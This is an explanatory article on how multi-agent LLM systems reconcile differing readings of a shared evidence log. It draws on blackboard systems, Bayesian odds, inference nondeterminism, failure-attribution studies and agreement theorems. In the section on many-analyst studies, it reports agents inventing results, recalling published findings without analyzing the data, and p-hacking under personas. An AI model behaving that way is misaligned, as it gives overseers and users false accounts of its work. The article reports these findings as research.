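# How to settle disagreements between AI agents that read the same evidence log

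## One log, several agents, one shared state

Many automated systems now give the same log to several AI agents, collect a separate account of events from each, and then have to act on a single account. The accounts often differ, even though every agent had the whole log. The problem of settling on one account has roots in distributed computing, voting theory, probability and the philosophy of disagreement, and most experiments on it with current AI models are only a year or two old.

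An agent is a program built on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model only produces text, and the program turns that text into actions. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026), a system design from Meta, describes a loop in which the agent observes its environment, calls the model to choose the next action, carries it out and repeats. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of 30 such products, finds that other definitions tend to stress autonomy, the pursuit of goals, and the ability to finish long and complex tasks. For settling disagreements, it matters most that an agent reads, reasons and then reports or acts.

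The agents read an evidence log, which is a numbered, append-only list of recorded events. "Append-only" means that a program may add an entry at the end but nobody may change or delete an earlier one, so a correction goes in as a new entry. Logs of this kind are ordinary infrastructure. *AgileLog* (2026) lists fraud monitoring and real-time analytics among their uses, and their two basic operations are appending a record and reading the records at given positions. In *L3M* (2026), a design for agents that keep their whole memory in such a log, each fact has its own record with a number and a timestamp. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) stores more in each entry, including who or what produced it and which earlier event triggered it. Anyone can then rebuild the system's state at any past moment by working forward from the first entry.

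This matters for disagreement because two agents that cite entry 17 are citing the same content, even a month apart. If the record could be edited, any disagreement might come from the agents having read different versions.

### Why more than one reader

Fault diagnosis shows fairly clearly why designers have several agents read the same record. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes the diagnosis of software failures in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. An early system with a single agent had trouble when the reported time of a fault was wrong, favored whatever cause the human reporter had suggested, and settled too soon on the first plausible explanation. The later system runs four or five agents in parallel, in separate sessions, each with a different diagnostic method. Only one of them sees the reporter's theory. The system ranks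 an explanation higher when several agents reach it separately.

The agents shared evidence partly to save money. In an earlier version, each agent searched the truck's recording for itself, at a median cost of about $21 per incident. Extracting the relevant events once for all the agents reduced that to $8.69. The group found the faulty file in 10 of 12 incidents, while a single agent with the same model and tools found it in 8 and cost $0.94 per incident. Two more successes in twelve incidents, all from one company's code, are weak evidence that the group is worth nine times the price. The two human experts also disagreed. One accepted an explanation among the group's top three in 9 cases, and the other did so in 4.

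The system eventually has to choose one action, since it cannot both withdraw a software release and leave it running. A claim is one statement that an agent accepts, rejects or leaves open after reading the log. The system has to turn the agents' claims into a shared state, which is the one set of claims that it records and acts on. A merge rule is any procedure for doing this. Voting is a merge rule, and so is letting whichever agent reports last overwrite the others, which a programmer can easily end up with by not thinking about how to merge the claims.

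The rule for settling disagreements can decide the outcome. *Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Shan, Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives a case from software security. Three agents, each running on a different model, read the same vulnerability advisory. Two report that a working attack is confirmed, and one reports that this is unknown. The system was run under two rules, with the same reports and policy each time. Under a majority vote, the shared state becomes "confirmed" and the system orders an immediate patch. Under a rule that writes "conflicting" whenever the agents differ, the system holds back. Holding back was the right answer in this case, which was synthetic and designed to have conflicting evidence.

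### Blackboards and their descendants

The arrangement predates language models. Nii (1986), in *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*, traces it to Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program developed between 1971 and 1976. Hearsay-II consisted of independent programs, called knowledge sources, that handled different tasks such as recognising words or parsing phrases. They communicated only through a shared database, the blackboard, where any of them could post a hypothesis or modify an existing one. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, give the example of a sound that might be "till" or "tell", followed by "Bob", then "rings" or "brings", so that one signal could be any of four phrases. Hearsay-II kept all the competing hypotheses, each with a credibility rating, and a hypothesis gained credibility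 when it fitted with others. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, it interpreted 90 percent of the test sentences correctly.

Lesser and Corkill (1983) extended the same idea to networks in *The Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed*. They simulated semi-autonomous nodes that tracked vehicles together, and could vary the amount of error in the nodes' input. In such sensor networks each node has its own view, so two nodes may disagree simply because one of them lacks data.

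Designers of LLM systems have returned to the shared store in a similar way. According to *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), early groups of LLM agents kept private memories and sent each other messages, which led to redundancy and fragmented context; shared memory eased these problems but brought new ones, such as agents contending to write to the same place. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) returns to the 1970s design, with agents that communicate solely through a blackboard and one agent whose job is to spot contradictions on it. A knowledge source in Hearsay-II mostly did its own part of the job, whereas an LLM agent can usually attempt the whole question, so three of them tend to produce three complete and competing answers.

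### The outage log

A small invented example will serve for everything that follows. A web service fails one afternoon, and the log of the outage has 40 entries. Agents A, B and C each read all 40 and report on three claims:

- p: the new release of the software was live before the first error.
- q: the errors came from code that the release changed.
- r: the release caused the outage.

The agents share a rule: r holds if and only if p and q both hold. That makes p and q the premises and r the conclusion. (The rule is a simplification. A surge in traffic might have broken the old code as well, and then a release could satisfy p and q and still be innocent. Fixing the rule in advance keeps the dispute on the premises.)

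| Agent | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| B | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| C | rejects | accepts | rejects |

Every agent obeys the rule, but no two agree on all three claims. B and C both clear the release, but each rejects the premise that the other accepts. A majority accepts p, a majority accepts q and a majority rejects r, so the majority positions together break the rule.

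The log can settle p. Entry 14 records the first error at 14:05 UTC. Entry 17, from the deployment tool, records that the release went live at 16:02 with offset +02:00, which is 14:02 UTC, three minutes before the first error. C overlooked the offset, read 16:02 as UTC, and concluded that the release came almost two hours after the first error. The entry numbers didn't reveal the mistake because entries are numbered in the order they reach the log, and the tool sent its record late.

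The log doesn't settle q. Entry 23 is an error trace that names a source file but no line number. The release rewrote one function in that file and left the others unchanged. A thinks the trace points to the rewritten function, B thinks it points to one of the old ones, and the other 39 entries don't help decide between them.

C's slip is realistic, at least for weaker models. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tested several LLMs on 500 realistic questions about time zones, clock changes and calendars. With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5-nano answered 73.2% exactly right and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 57.8%. These are small, cheap models, and many of the questions are harder than a two-hour offset (some ask about an hour that a clock change skips), so the strongest current models would probably get entry 17 wrong only rarely. Even so, Seegers and colleagues convert the key times to UTC before their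 analysts start. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), Riddell, Riddell and colleagues studied how six open models diagnose outages in cloud software. Their list of 16 reasoning failures includes "temporal misordering", in which the agent infers that a later event caused an earlier one.

The contrast between p and q also appears in real outage data. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, audited the failed diagnoses of an LLM system. They gave a second agent the correct answer and had it look for a trail from the evidence to that answer. If the signal was there and the system had missed it, they called the failure a "Reasoning Gap". If no available source held the signal, they called it "Data Ambiguity". C's mistake about p is a reasoning gap, and q is a case of data ambiguity. But their auditor knew the answer, which makes it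 easy to find a trail that nobody would have singled out from the evidence alone. Gopal and Krishnan therefore treat their count of ambiguous cases as a lower bound. During an outage nobody has the answer, so a system can detect that A, B and C differ without being able to tell whether the cause is a reasoning gap or ambiguous data.

### Reading, inference and action

Agents can disagree about the content of a single entry, what to conclude from the entries together, or what to do. A and C disagree about the content of entry 17, and converting one timestamp resolves it. A and B would describe entry 23 the same way, including the file name and missing line number, but they disagree about what to conclude from it and the list of changes in the release. Rereading the entry will not resolve that disagreement.

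Agents can agree on every claim and still disagree about what to do. Suppose two agents both put the probability of r at 0.5. Withdrawing the release is certain to cause ten minutes of downtime, and it saves an hour of downtime if r is true. The expected saving is 30 minutes, so the first agent withdraws the release. The second agent has noticed that withdrawal would also lose the afternoon's orders, which it counts as equal to another 45 minutes of downtime, so it leaves the release running. More evidence about the cause might change what either agent does, but they disagree about how harmful withdrawal is.

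That is a reason to keep the shared state separate from the decision based on it. Shan and colleagues did so by writing the policy as a program that runs on the shared state. When they asked an LLM to apply the policy instead, it chose the right action 24.2% of the time, against 100% for the program. The program's score is expected, since the correct answers in the test came from the policy itself, but the LLM's score shows that a system can hold the right claims and still take the wrong action.

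### Two meanings of "consensus"

Engineers and philosophers mean different things by consensus. In engineering, distributed consensus is a protocol by which separate machines record the same value, without testing whether the value is true. Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that in the classic schemes for keeping copies of a service in sync, the machines that vote typically decide the order of commands, not whether a command should run. If three servers hold copies of the shared state, such a protocol can make sure that all three contain the same entry, whether that entry is "r: rejected" or "r: accepted".

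In the other sense, consensus means that the agents believe the same thing. Experiments on LLM agents usually measure something in between. *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (2026) counts a group as having reached consensus when its members' publicly stated positions are close enough together, within a task-dependent tolerance. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), LLM agents propose numbers to each other and have no stake in which one is chosen, so the only test is whether they settle on the same one. They often failed even with no saboteur in the group, mostly by stalling or running out of time, and larger groups did worse. Neither measure tests whether the agents are right. Three agents could all state that r is false, and three servers could store that result correctly, even though it partly depends on C's misread timestamp.

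### Evidence as odds

To compare what agents conclude from an entry, it helps to have an exact account of how far an entry ought to move anyone. Bayes' rule gives one. It starts from the prior, the probability an agent gives a claim before reading the evidence, and it is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. For claim q and evidence E:

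$$\frac{P(q \mid E)}{P(\text{not } q \mid E)} = \frac{P(q)}{P(\text{not } q)} \times \frac{P(E \mid q)}{P(E \mid \text{not } q)}$$

The left side is the odds of q after reading the evidence. The right side is the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of this evidence if q is true divided by its probability if q is false. The overall probability of the evidence, which is usually hard to estimate, cancels out.

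Before reading entry 23, agent A considers q as likely as not, so its prior odds are 1 to 1. The rewritten function runs on nearly every request and the old ones seldom run, and A judges that a trace like this one is four times as likely if the fault is in the changed code as if it is elsewhere. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the new odds are 4 to 1 and the probability of q is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. An agent that can only accept q, reject it or leave it open needs a threshold, and 0.8 might be enough for A to accept q while a stricter agent leaves it open.

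The choice of prior hardly matters for p. Unless the clocks were wrong, the log would almost never put the release at 14:02 and the first error at 14:05 if the release had gone live after the error, so the likelihood ratio is large enough to outweigh any sensible prior. Entry 23 is much weaker evidence about q, so B can reject q without misreading the log, either by starting from a lower prior or by judging the likelihood ratio to be below one.

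## Why agents that read the same log disagree

Nobody types a prior into an LLM agent. When B decides that entry 23 points to old code, the decision comes out of a long computation over B's instructions, the log and the text B has already written. Another agent can get a different result from the same 40 entries, and so can B itself an hour later. Chance accounts for part of this, and the rest comes from how the designer built and instructed each agent. (An agent that never received part of the log has a simpler reason to disagree, which the outage example rules out.)

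### Drawing the next word

An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each point the model gives every possible next token *i* a score, z<sub>i</sub>, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The model then draws a token at random with those probabilities. T is the temperature, and raising it gives lower-scoring tokens a better chance of being drawn. Suppose an agent has written "the trace points to the" and the two likely next words are "rewritten", with a score of 2.0, and "old", with 1.6. At a temperature of 1 it writes "rewritten" about 60% of the time, and at 0.5 about 69%. One draw can change much of what follows, because the model takes its own earlier text as input. An agent that has written "old" will usually go on to explain why the fault lies in the old code.

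An agent can disagree with itself when it reads the same log more than once. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), four OpenAI models each read the same 20 transcripts of a coding agent's work three times, and each time named the step where the agent first went wrong. The newer models were much more consistent, at least on this task. GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer all three times on 19 transcripts, GPT-6.1 Sol on 15, GPT-5.5 on 6, and o3, the oldest of the four, on 5.

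### Rounding

Even at a temperature of zero, when the program always takes the token with the highest score, the same input often gives different text on different runs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces the problem to rounding. Computers store these scores with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. With three digits, adding 4 to 1,230 and then adding another 4 gives 1,230, because each step rounds back down. If the two 4s are added together first, the total is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

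A server handles requests from many users together in a batch, whose size changes with the load on the server and affects how the chip splits up its sums. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the same request sent twice may therefore get scores that differ in the last digit, which can change the token the model picks when two tokens have almost equal scores. When Thinking Machines Lab sent 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero, it got 80 different completions. The lab shows that the result is identical if the whole batch is identical, so the common explanation, that parallel processors finish in a random order, isn't the main cause.

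Servers often store the computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another request begins the same way, for example when three agents all start by reading the same 40 log entries. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) shows that reused and fresh computations can lead to different outputs even when the server handles one request at a time. It also cites a study in which changing only the software that runs the model moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

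Rounding can only change a choice that was already close. It might change an agent's conclusion about q, where the evidence is thin, but it should rarely change a careful agent's conclusion about p. However, even a harmless change early in the text, such as a different way of starting a sentence, can lead the agent to reason differently afterward.

### The order of the entries

An agent can read a log's entries out of order. It may search for "error" first, or fetch the log in pieces and start with the latest. Most LLMs process each token using only the tokens before it, so an agent reading the release time in entry 17 knows when the first error came only if it has already read entry 14.

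Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, gave 18 models the same questions with the same evidence in six different orders. They counted a question as flipped if the six answers were not all the same. When they shuffled passages of evidence, Gemini-Pro 3.1 flipped on 13% of questions, ChatGPT 5.5 on 23% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 24%, while the smallest open model they tested flipped on 72%. Two agents reading in two orders would disagree less often, since six answers give more chances for a mismatch. To see how much of the flipping was noise, they also ran two Gemini models six times on a single order, at temperature zero. Reordering the evidence produced substantially more flips than repeating the same order.

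Order can also affect when an agent stops reading. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), models diagnosed patients from evidence that arrived piece by piece. Reordering the evidence changed 29.0% to 52.9% of the final diagnoses, depending on the model, but some models had submitted a diagnosis before seeing everything. A fairer comparison uses only runs that had received the same evidence, in different orders, by a certain point. For every model but one (which seldom reached that point), these runs assigned very similar probabilities to the candidate diseases but still ended with different diagnoses in 6.2% to 20.6% of cases.

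Position matters most when a conclusion depends on many items. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) varied the position of the items supporting the majority answer in a long input. Every model lost at least 40 percentage points of accuracy between its best and worst arrangement, and over half of them did worst with the majority in the middle. Models that reason at length before answering seem less affected by position. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026), they generally changed less than ordinary models when conflicting evidence was moved from before the correct evidence to after it.

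### Different models on one transcript

Two agents built on different models can disagree in the same way on every run, because the companies behind the models trained them on different data and rewarded different behavior. The closest evidence for logs comes from work on transcripts of failed agents. These transcripts are effectively evidence logs, since they are numbered and every reader can see them in full. This work studies *automated failure attribution*, which *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines as finding the earliest step whose error ultimately made the run fail.

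Shen and colleagues gave four models 57 transcripts, 47 from failed runs and 10 from successful ones, without telling the models that some runs had succeeded. The two GPT-6 models named the same step, or both found no mistake, in 52 transcripts. Among pairs from different families, GPT-5.5 and o3 agreed most often, on 21 transcripts. All four models agreed on 3.

Some of that gap is noise, because GPT-5.5 and o3 often failed to repeat their own answers. But the models also differed in what they counted as a mistake. The GPT-6 models found one in all but one of the 47 failed runs and in 8 of the 10 successful runs, and they typically placed it about a quarter of the way through. o3 found no mistake in 13 of the failed runs, and when it did find one, it typically placed it about halfway through. All four models come from OpenAI, so agents from different companies may disagree more than these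 did.

Shen and colleagues also checked the answers without relying on anyone's opinion. They restarted the coding agent many times from successive points in each failed run and measured how often it succeeded. They counted the step with the largest drop in the success rate as the decisive one. The four models gave 188 answers on the failed runs, and 7 of them named the decisive step. That figure is too harsh, because in 30 of the 47 runs the chance of success fell gradually over many steps, and when the researchers simulated their own procedure, it found the same decisive step only 28% of the time. A more telling result is that the chance of success did not drop at all at 64 of the 95 distinct steps that the models named and the researchers tested directly.

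Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and a person with a background in software engineering also read 30 of the same failed runs. They gave the same answer on 15, and each agreed with the other more often than with any of the four OpenAI models. The researchers then tested 12 of the steps that Claude had named and 10 that the person had named. The chance of success did not drop at 9 of Claude's steps or at 5 of the person's.

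To compare models against a known answer, Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, used 311 runs of a text-game agent, each with one error planted at a known step. GPT-4.1 found the step in 58.8% of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. But the planting had left traces in the wording, and a simple word-counting program that Xu and Gao trained to look at each step alone found the error in all 311 runs. A system trained on such data could score perfectly without having learned to diagnose anything. On 55 failures that agents had produced on their own, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each found the first faulty step 54.5% of the time, and the word-counting program found it 20.0% of the time.

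People don't fully agree on this task either. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators with experience building such systems first worked separately. Their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The step is also harder for LLMs to identify. Every method compared in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds the faulty step less often than the faulty agent. Some failures may have no single first mistake, so *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for several perspectives on the same failure.

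High agreement would not have shown that the models were right, since models can share mistakes. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models that diagnosed students' errors in tutoring dialogues agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with human experts.

### Personas and choices of method

Designers often give agents different instructions on purpose. Seegers and colleagues, for example, assigned each agent its own diagnostic method. A stronger version of this is a persona, a paragraph in the instructions that gives the agent a character or point of view. A persona can change which evidence the agent looks for and how much it needs before it reaches a conclusion. In a long analysis, it can also influence dozens of small decisions.

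The largest experiment on this gave AI agents datasets to analyze, where a log would have been simpler. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, set up agents that each received a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. The agents cleaned the data, chose a statistical model, ran it and stated whether the hypothesis held, with no human involved. The researchers fixed the quantity in advance so that two agents could not disagree merely by answering different questions. There were three datasets:

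- records of football referees, for testing whether they give more red cards to dark-skinned players;
- a randomized trial of programmers, for testing whether AI assistance makes them slower;
- a long-running American election survey, for testing whether people who watch more television news show a tighter link between their ideology and their views on policy.

The analysts were four LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models), each working under five personas, for a total of 4,946 runs. One persona was neutral, one was told that the hypothesis was implausible, and one was told that it was plausible. The fourth was told to look for analyses that supported the hypothesis while staying within conventional practice. The fifth was openly encouraged to p-hack, which means to keep trying analyses until one works.

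In pilot runs, some agents had reported invented results, and others had recalled the published findings without analyzing the data. So an AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its own instructions, read the full transcript of every run, including the code and its output. It passed 3,303 runs, or 67%. It rejected 21% of the runs by the most sceptical persona and 57% of those by the persona told to p-hack. Among the models, it rejected 18% of the runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents and 48% of those by Qwen3 Coder agents.

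On the election survey, the agents disagreed even about the direction of the effect, with estimates ranging from negative to positive among the runs that passed the audit. In all three datasets, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from the most sceptical persona to the most confirmation-seeking one, by 34 percentage points on the election survey and by 66 on the programmer trial. The audit narrowed this gap, mainly by removing the most aggressive runs, but did not close it. Most of the difference between personas came from telling agents to look for support, while merely telling them that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

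The auditor was one of the four models under test, so it may have shared some of the analysts' blind spots. That could affect how many runs it passed, but it is unlikely to explain why runs that passed the same audit still disagreed.

The football data came from a study of human researchers. In 2018 Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records and the same question, and 20 teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players while 9 did not. The estimated odds ratios ran from 0.89 to 2.93, or from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players to nearly three times the odds. Nobody had assigned these teams a persona, and their prior beliefs had little to do with their results. Competent readers of the same data therefore disagreed widely before AI agents existed. With agents, however, an operator can move the whole spread of conclusions by editing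 a paragraph, which no organizer could do with 29 university teams.

### Where the analyses split

Agents that read the same log disagree because they make many small decisions, a good number of which they never mention. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models a fairly routine analysis. The models had to combine twelve yearly files of public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada, find the people who had been reappointed, and test whether the reappointment rate was related to the number of appointments. Each model ran ten times at every combination of two prompt styles and four temperature settings, for 480 runs in all. Runs with identical settings gave different estimates, even at temperature zero. The estimates fell into distinct clusters depending on how a run handled choices the instructions left open, namely how to sort the records, what to do with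 missing values, and which entry counted as a person's first appointment. Most runs still found no significant relationship, but a few would have led a reader to report one.

In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) searched the code of 204 of the football analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19 by the human teams for every point where an analyst had made a choice. They found 3,946. After merging equivalent choices, they had 777 options, which they grouped into 317 forks. A fork is a question that analysts could answer in mutually exclusive ways.

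Most forks hardly matter, either because few analyses reach them or because nearly all analyses take the same branch. To find the others, Balaji and colleagues computed an effective number of options for each fork, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares of analyses choosing each option. An even split between two options gives 2, and a 90 to 10 split gives about 1.2. Only 17 forks scored above 1.5 and came up in at least a quarter of the analyses. In analyses held back for testing, the choices made at those 17 forks predicted about a quarter of the variation in verdicts. The largest single factor was how the analyst calculated the margin of uncertainty around the estimate.

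Between 7% and 9% of the decisions appeared only in the code, not in the written report. Two agents that compare only their reports may therefore never find the choice that caused their disagreement.

A persona can influence these choices without any instruction to cheat. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents one paragraph stating a belief, such as support for or opposition to immigration, and told them all to analyze the data rigorously. "Garden of forking paths" is a statisticians' name for the many defensible analyses that one dataset allows. The study covered four questions, with two opposed personas per question and 20 agents per persona. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of its hundred results to report.

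The agents' average estimates of immigration's effect on support for the welfare state differed by 0.020 between the two personas. Among 42 human teams that had analyzed the same survey, the estimates of researchers for and against immigration differed by 0.028, so a paragraph of instructions reproduced about 72% of the human gap. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics looked at 40 of them, and 31 of those passed with a majority of reviewers. These reviewers did not agree well with one another, which weakens a pass as evidence of quality.

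Miao and colleagues also recorded how the gap developed. In the first round the two personas got nearly identical results. The difference grew round by round as each persona tried more of the analyses that tended to favor its side, and grew again when each agent picked the result to report. At one point two agents were looking at the same weak negative association. The agent with the anti-immigration persona took it as evidence that immigration erodes support for welfare. The other attributed it to differences between countries and set out to control for them. A and B disagree about entry 23 in much the same way, since both read the same entry and one of them thinks it needs explaining away.

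Bertran and colleagues saw little effect from only stating that a hypothesis was plausible, while Miao and colleagues saw a clear effect from a stated belief. They measured different things, but the length of the search probably matters too. When an agent has a hundred results to choose from, a slight bias has many chances to add up. An agent that reads 40 log entries and answers three questions makes far fewer choices, so personas should distort its answers less. Investigating a real outage is much more like analyzing a survey, because there can be millions of log lines and the agent has to decide which hour to examine, which services to include and whether a retried request counts as a second error.

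### What repetition averages out

Some of these causes change each time an agent runs, and others stay the same. Let x<sub>ir</sub> be the log-odds that agent *i* gives claim q on run *r* (the logarithm of the odds, which turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition). Then one can write

$$x_{ir} = t + b_i + e_{ir}$$

where t is the log-odds that the log really supports, b<sub>i</sub> is a lean that agent *i* carries into every run, and e<sub>ir</sub> is the part that changes from run to run. If the e<sub>ir</sub> are independent, average zero and have variance σ², the average of n runs has variance σ²/n. With enough runs the noise all but disappears and the average settles on t + b<sub>i</sub>. Suppose entry 23 really supports only even odds on q, so that t is 0, and A has a lean of 1.4. A thousand runs of A would then settle on odds of about 4 to 1, with great precision and in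 the wrong place.

The random draw of words belongs in e. Rounding differences mostly belong there too, since the load on the server changes from one moment to the next. The underlying model and the persona belong in b. The order of the log entries can belong in either. If each run reads the entries in a fresh random order, the effect of order averages out across runs. If every run reads them from 1 to 40, the effect stays in b, and it may push every agent the same way, so that no disagreement appears.

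Agents' choices of method vary partly because of noise and partly because of a consistent lean. Cui and Alexander's runs scattered across several clusters under identical settings, which is noise, although a few large jumps take more runs to average out than many small ones. The personas in Miao's experiment consistently shifted the choices to one side, and repeating the runs of one persona would only have measured that shift more precisely. Cui and Alexander recommend running an analysis many times and using models from at least two providers. The repeats help average out the noise, and a second provider might reveal a different lean.

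Repetition has another limit when an agent can only accept or reject a claim. As the number of runs grows, the majority becomes more likely to match the agent's most common answer, right or wrong. If C reads the offset in entry 17 correctly on 70% of runs, a majority of five independent runs will be right about 84% of the time. At 30%, the majority will be right only about 16% of the time, which is worse than a single run.

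Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how much two agents differ. If A accepts q on six runs out of ten and B on four, the agents may hardly differ, and their disagreement on a single run may be mostly chance. If A accepts q on all ten runs and B rejects it on all ten, more runs will not resolve the disagreement.

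## What a disagreement means when the evidence is identical

Suppose A accepts q every time it reads the outage log and B rejects it every time. When two people disagree like this, often one has seen something the other hasn't. But A and B have read the same 40 entries, so neither can tell the other about an event it missed. Under Bayes' rule, their disagreement has few other possible explanations.

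### The ways to differ

Take the logarithm of both sides of the rule for each agent, and subtract:

$$\log O_A - \log O_B = (\log \pi_A - \log \pi_B) + (\log L_A - \log L_B)$$

Here O is an agent's odds on q after reading the log, π is its prior odds and L is its likelihood ratio. If two agents end up with different odds, they must have had different prior odds, different likelihood ratios, or both, unless an agent misapplied Bayes' rule by misreading an entry or making an arithmetic error.

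A started from even odds, used a likelihood ratio of 4 and ended at a probability of 0.8. Suppose B ends at 0.2, which is odds of 1 to 4. B may agree with A about the trace but have started from odds of 1 to 16 because it thinks releases hardly ever break anything. B may instead have started from even odds and think that a trace like entry 23 is four times as likely to come from one of the old functions. Or B may share both of A's numbers and have made a mistake in the calculation.

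All of these appear in the shared state as "q: rejected". A system could ask each agent for its prior and likelihood ratio along with its verdict to learn whether the agents disagree about releases in general or about this trace. The answers would only be a guide, since an LLM can state a prior without having used one.

C's rejection of p is a mistake in the strict sense, because C updated on a release at 16:02 UTC that is not in the log. Agents can therefore have the same log and still reason from different evidence.

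### Aumann's theorem

The best-known result on rational disagreement concerns agents who have seen different things. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. A posterior is the probability someone gives the event after seeing their own information. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on indefinitely.

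The proof starts with a list of every way the world might be. Each person's information divides the list into cells and tells them only which of their cells contains the truth. Let M be the smallest set that contains the truth and is made up of whole cells for each person. If it is common knowledge that the first person's posterior for an event is q₁, their posterior must be q₁ in every one of their cells inside M, because otherwise somebody along the chain of "knows that the other knows" would have to allow for a different number. The event therefore has probability q₁ in M as a whole. The same reasoning applied to the second person's posterior, q₂, gives the event probability q₂ in M. Because the two share a prior, the event has only one probability in M, so q₁ equals q₂.

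When agents hold different evidence, one can learn a lot from another's probability alone, as this example shows. A fault has four equally likely causes, numbered 1 to 4, and agents X and Y each want the probability that the cause is 1 or 4. X's log shows whether the cause is in the pair 1 and 2 or the pair 3 and 4. Y's log shows only whether it is 4. The true cause is 1.

X announces 1/2, as it would have for either pair. Y knows that the cause is 1, 2 or 3, and announces 1/3. X already knew that the cause wasn't 4, so it repeats 1/2. If the cause had been 3, X would have worked that out from Y's announcement and dropped to zero. Y therefore concludes from the repetition that the cause is 1 or 2 and moves to 1/2, so they agree without either having mentioned a log entry.

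With a shared log, all this machinery is idle. The agents have the same cells because they have the same information. If they also have the same prior, they compute the same probability from the same entries, and they needn't exchange anything or know anything about each other. The theorem is still useful in reverse, because it implies that agents who differ over a shared log either started from different priors or made a mistake. ("Prior" here covers the likelihood ratio too, since Aumann's prior is a probability for every combination of events.)

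LLM agents don't share a prior just because their makers trained them on much the same text. In *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?*, Konigsberg points out that the closest thing a model has to a prior is its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and that two training runs on the same text produce different weights. Two copies of one model come much closer to having a common prior, although they can still give different answers.

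### More shared data

Agents with different priors might still come to agree if they keep reading the same log. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that the agents' probabilities for everything still to come draw together as the shared record grows, provided neither agent gives probability zero to something the other thinks might happen. Each agent is certain from the start that the probabilities will converge. *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) describes the theorem's condition as agreement on which events are possible.

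QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* uses the example of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One agent initially expects heads on about 11% of flips and the other on about 89%. After both see the same 600 flips, they put the chance of heads on the next flip at about 63.5% and 64.7%. Their probabilities for some more detailed questions about the whole sequence of future flips still differ by as much as 23 percentage points, down from 99.

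The reason lies in the ratio of the probabilities that the two agents gave to the record so far. Each new entry multiplies this ratio by one agent's probability for that entry divided by the other's. Under Blackwell and Dubins's condition, the ratio settles at some positive number. Each new factor must then be close to one, so the agents give nearly the same probability to whatever comes next.

Agreement about future entries would not necessarily settle A and B's disagreement, which is about the cause of the entries they already have. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that agents can agree about the next entry and still disagree forever about the cause, even when they are only slightly unsure what the data indicate.

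Their central example can be applied to error traces. Suppose that every trace is of type a or type b. Agent X thinks that 70% will be of type a if the new code is at fault, and 30% if the old code is. Agent Y thinks 72% and 28%. Both expect the true share to be within half a percentage point of one of their own figures, but allow a tiny chance that the traces have nothing to do with the fault, in which case all shares are equally likely. X starts with a probability of 1/3 that the new code is at fault, and Y with 2/3.

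The share of type a settles at 70%. X expected this and becomes almost certain that the new code is at fault. But 70% matches neither figure Y expected, so Y concludes that the traces are uninformative, a possibility it had given only a tiny chance, and returns to its prior of 2/3. More traces make the 70% estimate more precise but don't change either agent's belief. Oddly, each agent could have foreseen this, because each was nearly sure at the outset that it would learn the truth and the other would not.

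Doubts of this kind are reasonable. Acemoglu and his coauthors imagine inspectors who find nuclear residue at three sites in a country and conclude that the country has a secret weapons program. If the inspectors then found residue everywhere, they would start to suspect their instruments.

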